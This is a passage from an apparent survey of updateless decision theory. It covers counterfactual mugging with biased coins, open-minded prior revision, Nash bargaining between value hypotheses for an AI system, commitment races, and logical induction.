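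Let *h* be the probability that the official toss lands heads, given the demonstrations. With this prior, *h* = (*k* + 1)/(*n* + 2) after *k* heads in *n* demonstrations.

Suppose first that Omega considers only what the agent would have done after the demonstrations it really saw. The policy of paying after those demonstrations is then worth, in the worlds where they occur,

−$10 × *h* + $100 × (1 − *h*) = $100 − $110 × *h*

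so the agent should pay if *h* is below 10/11. After eight heads in a row *h* is 9/10 and it pays. Nine in a row make *h* exactly 10/11, which is a tie, and after ten it refuses. These are the choices of someone who has updated on the demonstrations but not on the official toss.

Now suppose that Omega ignores which demonstrations the agent saw. After tails, it gives the $100 with a probability equal to the combined prior probability of all the demonstrations after which the agent would pay. Take one possible series of demonstrations, with prior probability *s*. A policy of paying after that series costs $10 when the series occurs and the official toss lands heads, an expected cost of *s* × *h* × $10. It also raises the chance of getting $100 by *s* in every world where the official toss lands tails, whatever the demonstrations were. Those worlds have a combined prior probability of one half,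 so the expected benefit is *s* × $50. The gain is therefore

*s* × ($50 − $10 × *h*)

which is positive whatever the agent has seen. It should pay even after a hundred heads in a row.

Demski and colleagues explain this result by saying the agent treats the official toss "just as if the coin were fair", since the average bias is fair. This explanation gives the right answer at these stakes, but not in general. If Omega asks for *c* and offers *R*, the gain is *s* × (*R*/2 − *c* × *h*), so the agent should pay when *h* is below *R*/(2*c*). With a fair coin, it should pay whenever *R* is above *c*. Suppose Omega asks for $10 and offers $12. Under the fair-coin rule the agent would pay, but it should pay only if *h* is below 0.6, and after three heads in a row *h* is 0.8. If the offer is $8, the agent would never pay under the fair-coin rule, but it should pay when *h* is below 0.4. The agent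 can safely ignore the demonstrations and pay only when *R* is at least twice *c*.

The fair-coin rule becomes exact if Omega weights each series by its probability given that the official toss lands heads, as Omega would naturally do if it imagined the whole history again with a different ending. The weight of a series is then 2 × *s* × *h* instead of *s*, and the gain from paying after it is *s* × *h* × (*R* − *c*), which is positive whenever *R* is greater than *c*.

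Behind all these cases is a standard rule for splitting up an expected utility. If φ is the supposition that the agent responds in a certain way, and exactly one of the observations *o* will occur, then

E*ₚ*(*u* | φ) = Σ*ₒ* *p*(*o* | φ) × E*ₚ*(*u* | φ, *o*)

When an agent's response to one observation changes neither the probability of any observation nor the payoffs after other observations, it affects only one term in the expected-utility sum. The agent can then choose as if it had updated on that observation. Demski and colleagues conclude that a UDT agent acts updatefully unless it thinks it has a good reason not to. A poor prior can lead the agent to mistake many bad reasons for good ones.

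### Revising the prior

An agent may also fail to consider some possibilities. In *Open-minded updatelessness*, Macé, Clifton and Kollin (2023) ask what an updateless agent should do when it thinks of a possibility it had never considered. A closed-minded agent ignores the new possibility and keeps to its plan. An open-minded agent works out what prior it should have had if it had thought of the possibility at the outset. It then follows the policy that is best under that prior, among those consistent with what it has already done.

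In their example, Alice plays chicken against a driver who predicts her perfectly and moves first. She gets 0 if he swerves and she drives on, −1 if she swerves while he drives on, and −10 if they crash. An ordinary driver swerves if he predicts that she will drive on whatever he does, so Alice plans to drive on. But this driver heads straight at her. It occurs to her only now that some drivers are crazy and never swerve.

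Suppose Alice decides that she should have given crazy drivers a prior probability of 20 per cent. Under that prior, always driving on is worth 0.2 × (−10) = −2. Swerving whenever the other driver comes straight at her is worth −1, because an ordinary driver would predict the swerve and drive on too, so she swerves. If she settles on 5 per cent instead, driving on is worth −0.5, so she keeps to her plan and crashes. An updateful driver would swerve in both cases because she would update on the car in front of her, which Alice still does not do.

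Her open-mindedness also lets an ordinary driver exploit her. If he knows that she will settle on 20 per cent, he can drive at her just to make her think of crazy drivers, and she will swerve. A closed-minded Alice would have forced him to swerve, but would also have crashed into every crazy driver. Macé and colleagues conclude that an agent cannot always follow the best policy by its revised prior and also be safe from this kind of manipulation, and they would rather accept the manipulation. How an agent should set the revised prior is a separate problem. One proposal keeps the ratios between its old probabilities fixed, but critics point out that a new possibility can be evidence about the old ones.

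An open-minded agent might still prefer to freeze its present prior, in which case the design would not tile. Macé and colleagues think an agent would prefer this only if revision takes too much computation, if it expects to acquire beliefs or preferences it does not now endorse, or if others treat it differently for being open-minded. For example, a frozen policy may be easier for others to simulate, and so be a more effective commitment. Macé and colleagues offer these conditions as a first view and leave a rigorous treatment to later work.

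The theorem for UDT 1.1 does not settle the matter, because it compares all policies by a single prior. Suppose an agent's present prior makes paying Omega worth $45, and the agent expects to revise that prior and refuse. By its present prior, binding itself to pay is worth $45. It has no wish to bind itself only if it regards the revised prior as a better guide. Demski argues that it can consistently do so. An agent that could write out a rival set of beliefs in full would prefer its own, but Alice can think that Bob's beliefs are more accurate than hers without knowing what they are. In symbols, for any statement *X*, she can have

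P*_Alice*(*X* | P*_Bob*(*X*) = *y*) = *y*

and she can defer in the same way to her own later beliefs. This makes trust in a revised prior possible, but the agent still has to have some reason for it.

### Hypotheses that care about other worlds

Demski's own case for revising a prior concerns people who want to give an AI system their prior but do not know exactly what it is. If they have narrowed it down to two candidates and the system can find out which is right, they want the system to do so and act on that prior. A reader objected that ordinary UDT already does this. Suppose one envelope contains $100, opening another loses $10,000, and a long calculation would show which is which. A UDT agent does the calculation and opens the right envelope if it has time, and otherwise opens neither.

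Demski answered with an example he developed in *Geometric UDT* (2025). Designers think human values require filling the universe with either puppies or rainbows, and they give each hypothesis a probability of one half. Their system will learn within seconds which is correct. Filling the universe with puppies is worth 90 if the puppy hypothesis is correct, and filling it with rainbows is worth 100 if the rainbow hypothesis is correct.

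If each hypothesis assigns value only to what happens in the world where it is true, UDT learns as the designers hope. But a hypothesis may also assign value to what happens in the other world. Someone who cares about puppies might want them to exist wherever they could, including worlds where people care about rainbows. Demski calls such hypotheses "nosy neighbors", a name he credits to Diffractor, and thinks human values may well be like this. The table gives each policy's expected utility when both hypotheses give the two worlds equal weight.

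| Policy | Own world only | Both worlds |
|---|---|---|
| Always make puppies | 45 | 90 |
| Always make rainbows | 50 | 100 |
| Make whatever the true hypothesis values | 95 | 95 |
| Make whatever the false hypothesis values | 0 | 95 |

With nosy neighbours, the system always makes rainbows, even after it has discovered that people want puppies.

Demski's remedy treats the choice of policy as a bargain between the hypotheses. The default is the policy an updateful agent would follow, and the system chooses the policy that maximises the product of the hypotheses' gains over that default. This is the Nash bargaining solution from game theory. In the example, the default scores 90 under the puppy hypothesis and 100 under the rainbow hypothesis, and no other policy improves on both. The system therefore keeps to the default, as though the puppy hypothesis had a probability of 10/19 and all the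 policies in the table were tied. Demski calls this a "fair" prior, as opposed to the "honest" prior with equal odds.

In the proposal's simplest form, the system would do best by making neither puppies nor rainbows, because the two losses multiply to a positive number, (−90) × (−100) = 9,000. A reader noted that this is easy to fix, for instance by requiring that the outcome be no worse than the default under any hypothesis. A harder problem arises if two hypotheses assign exactly opposite values to outcomes. Any gain under one is then a loss under the other, so no bargain can benefit both. A broad enough set of hypotheses will contain an opposite for every member.

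Another reader asked why the system should not simply make rainbows, if both hypotheses care about both worlds and rainbows are easier to make. Demski replied that this would be right if people wanted both equally, but the odds in the example describe their ignorance of what they want. He argued that bargaining does better by their true values, whatever those are. That is true compared with an updateful system, but if the rainbow hypothesis is correct, the bargain yields 100 and always making rainbows would have yielded 200. The bargain works more like insurance. It lowers expected utility by 5 under the honest prior and protects people who want puppies from getting none.

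### Learning and strategic advantage

Soto doubts that any of these schemes can avoid a basic trade-off. In *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*, he argues that an agent that learns a digit of π can use it in other problems, but if it lets the digit affect its answer to Omega, it no longer coordinates with the version of itself that would have learned a different digit. The same trade-off applies to every other fact. Many theories fall between updating on everything and updating on nothing, and Soto sees no general way to choose among them.

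The trade-off would disappear if the agent knew every use it would have for the digit. It could commit to using the digit on a television quiz and ignoring it when Omega called, much as a selected procedure can answer a mathematics question and still take one box. But agents rarely know what problems they will face. Nor can an agent avoid the trade-off by learning everything first and then deciding which facts to use. It has already given up the strategic advantage if that decision depends on what it has learned, and it is still being updateless if the decision does not.

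Omega's offers are rare, but Soto thinks bargaining regularly creates the same conflict. In *The "Commitment Races" problem*, Kokotajlo (2019) describes agents he calls consequentialists, who choose entirely by expected consequences, even if someone else's malice produced their options. Because such agents give in to others' firm commitments, they race to commit first, like the two updateless drivers. Kokotajlo warns that committing too soon can lead to disaster.

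Soto adds that even thinking about an opponent can do harm. A driver in a game of chicken may work out that the other will not swerve, which leaves her no better option than to swerve herself. If she fears this, she may commit to going straight before she has thought at all. Suppose both drivers have Alice's payoffs and expect that if they wait they will end up swerving, which is worth −1. Each thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that the other has already committed, so committing looks better, at −0.5, and they both commit and crash.

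Some problems between agents do not start such a race. *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* separates collective action problems, such as the prisoner's dilemma, from bargaining problems, such as chicken. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player can commit to cooperating if and only if the other does. In a bargaining problem, the players may disagree about which of several good outcomes to aim for, and a conditional promise to cooperate does not settle that disagreement.

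Yudkowsky objects to Soto's description of an updateless agent as afraid to learn. He argues that learning means responding to new information as one's past self would have wanted, so an agent never has to stay ignorant. This is correct for a UDT 1.1 agent with a fixed prior, since its policy can always ignore a fact. But Soto's worry also covers agents whose priors leave out much of what matters. Their past selves may have wanted something foolish, and an agent that has not finished choosing its policy may choose differently after more thought.

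Yudkowsky also thinks that commitment races occur only between agents that respond foolishly to commitments. Suppose two players have $10 to divide, and one demands $6 and threatens to leave both with nothing if the other refuses. The other thinks $5 is fair, so he agrees with a probability slightly below 5/6. The first player then expects slightly less than $5, so she gains nothing by her demand, however early she made it. The second player expects about $3.33, less than the $4 he would get by giving in, but his policy gives her no reason to threaten him.

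This works well against a player who can foresee the response and wants only money. If the first player sincerely believes that $6 is her fair share, she may keep demanding it, and the two players will lose the whole $10 about one time in six, which is still far better than certain conflict. Soto still worries that agents with different priors may settle on very different ideas of fairness, and Kokotajlo is less sure than Yudkowsky that a good solution exists. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* proposed that an agent should commit before it simulates its opponent, but its author reported a potentially fatal flaw in the argument in April 2025.

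Commitments also matter less when nobody can predict them. In Soto's version of counterfactual mugging, Omega asks for $100 and offers $1,000. If Omega predicts payers and refusers with equal accuracy, paying is better only if that accuracy exceeds 55 per cent. A reader pointed out that an agent can defeat even a much more powerful predictor by basing its choice on a random number, so agents that have reason to hide their plans may never start a race.

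Soto personally thinks it less than 50 per cent likely that most superintelligent agents would converge on a high, shared level of updatelessness and avoid commitment races. He accepts that patterns in what is safe to learn might make the problem manageable in practice. He mentions unpublished work by Diffractor in which updateless policies eventually do well, assuming the world contains few facts that are harmful to learn.

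### Observations for an agent that is still calculating

It is also unclear what counts as an observation for a UDT agent with computational uncertainty. In the biased-coin problem, the agent sees some tosses, and its policy assigns a response to each possible series. But an agent that works on a mathematics problem for an hour may change its mind without seeing anything new. Demski and colleagues therefore propose treating the agent's entire state of belief as its observation.

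To compare policies, the agent then needs a probability for each belief state it might later have. A logical inductor cannot supply these directly. At any time it has assigned probabilities to only finitely many statements, and a statement that lists all of those probabilities is far longer than any of those statements, while the list for a later day is longer still.

Sam Eisenstat proposed a partial solution in unpublished work, which Demski and colleagues describe as Bayesian logical induction. It separates "small" statements, which the inductor actually prices, from "large" ones, whose prices can be set freely without breaking the inductor's guarantees. Statements about tomorrow's full price list are large, and Eisenstat sets their probabilities by two main rules. First, today's probability for any statement, conditional on tomorrow's list being *Q*, must equal its price in *Q*. Second,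 a statement's price today must equal the average of its possible prices tomorrow, weighted by how likely each list is.

Suppose a statement costs 40 cents today, and the inductor assigns equal probability to two possible price lists for tomorrow, one with the statement at 10 cents and the other at 70. The average is 40 cents, as the second rule requires. If the second list appears, the price rises to 70 cents, as it would if the inductor had updated by Bayes' rule on which list was correct. The change in belief now counts as the result of an observation, so UDT can assign a response to it.

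Eisenstat's rules still allow absurd beliefs. An inductor could satisfy them by being certain that tomorrow's prices will be the same as today's. The average would be correct, but the inductor would have given any change of price a probability of zero. This certainty would probably conflict with its small beliefs, since an inductor learns from experience that its prices change. Demski and colleagues accept that the construction is incomplete for this reason.

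UDT also has to estimate what would happen if it took a given action in a given state of belief. These suppositions are large statements too, so the agent must extend what it knows about simple cases to cases it cannot yet write down. Demski and colleagues suggest two conditions that might help. One is that the expected value of *A* + *B* should equal the expected value of *A* plus that of *B*. The other, from Soto, is that an agent should believe each instance of a general rule at least as strongly as the rule itself, even when the instance is a large statement. For example, an agent that is 90 per cent sure that Omega always keeps its word should be at least 90 per cent sure that Omega will keep it in any particular state of belief the agent might reach.

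Demski and colleagues conjecture that some version of these conditions would allow UDT 1.0 to work with computational uncertainty and lead to more realistic tiling results than their theorem for UDT 1.0, but they have not proved it. Coherent probabilities alone would not remove the lizards from a prior. The agent's early beliefs would also have to be free of spurious connections between one line of thought and the payoffs of another. In 2023, Soto and Demski specified a version of UDT for logical inductors with extra conditions of this general kind. That version did not lead to a tiling theorem, and Demski and colleagues judge that it was not very good.
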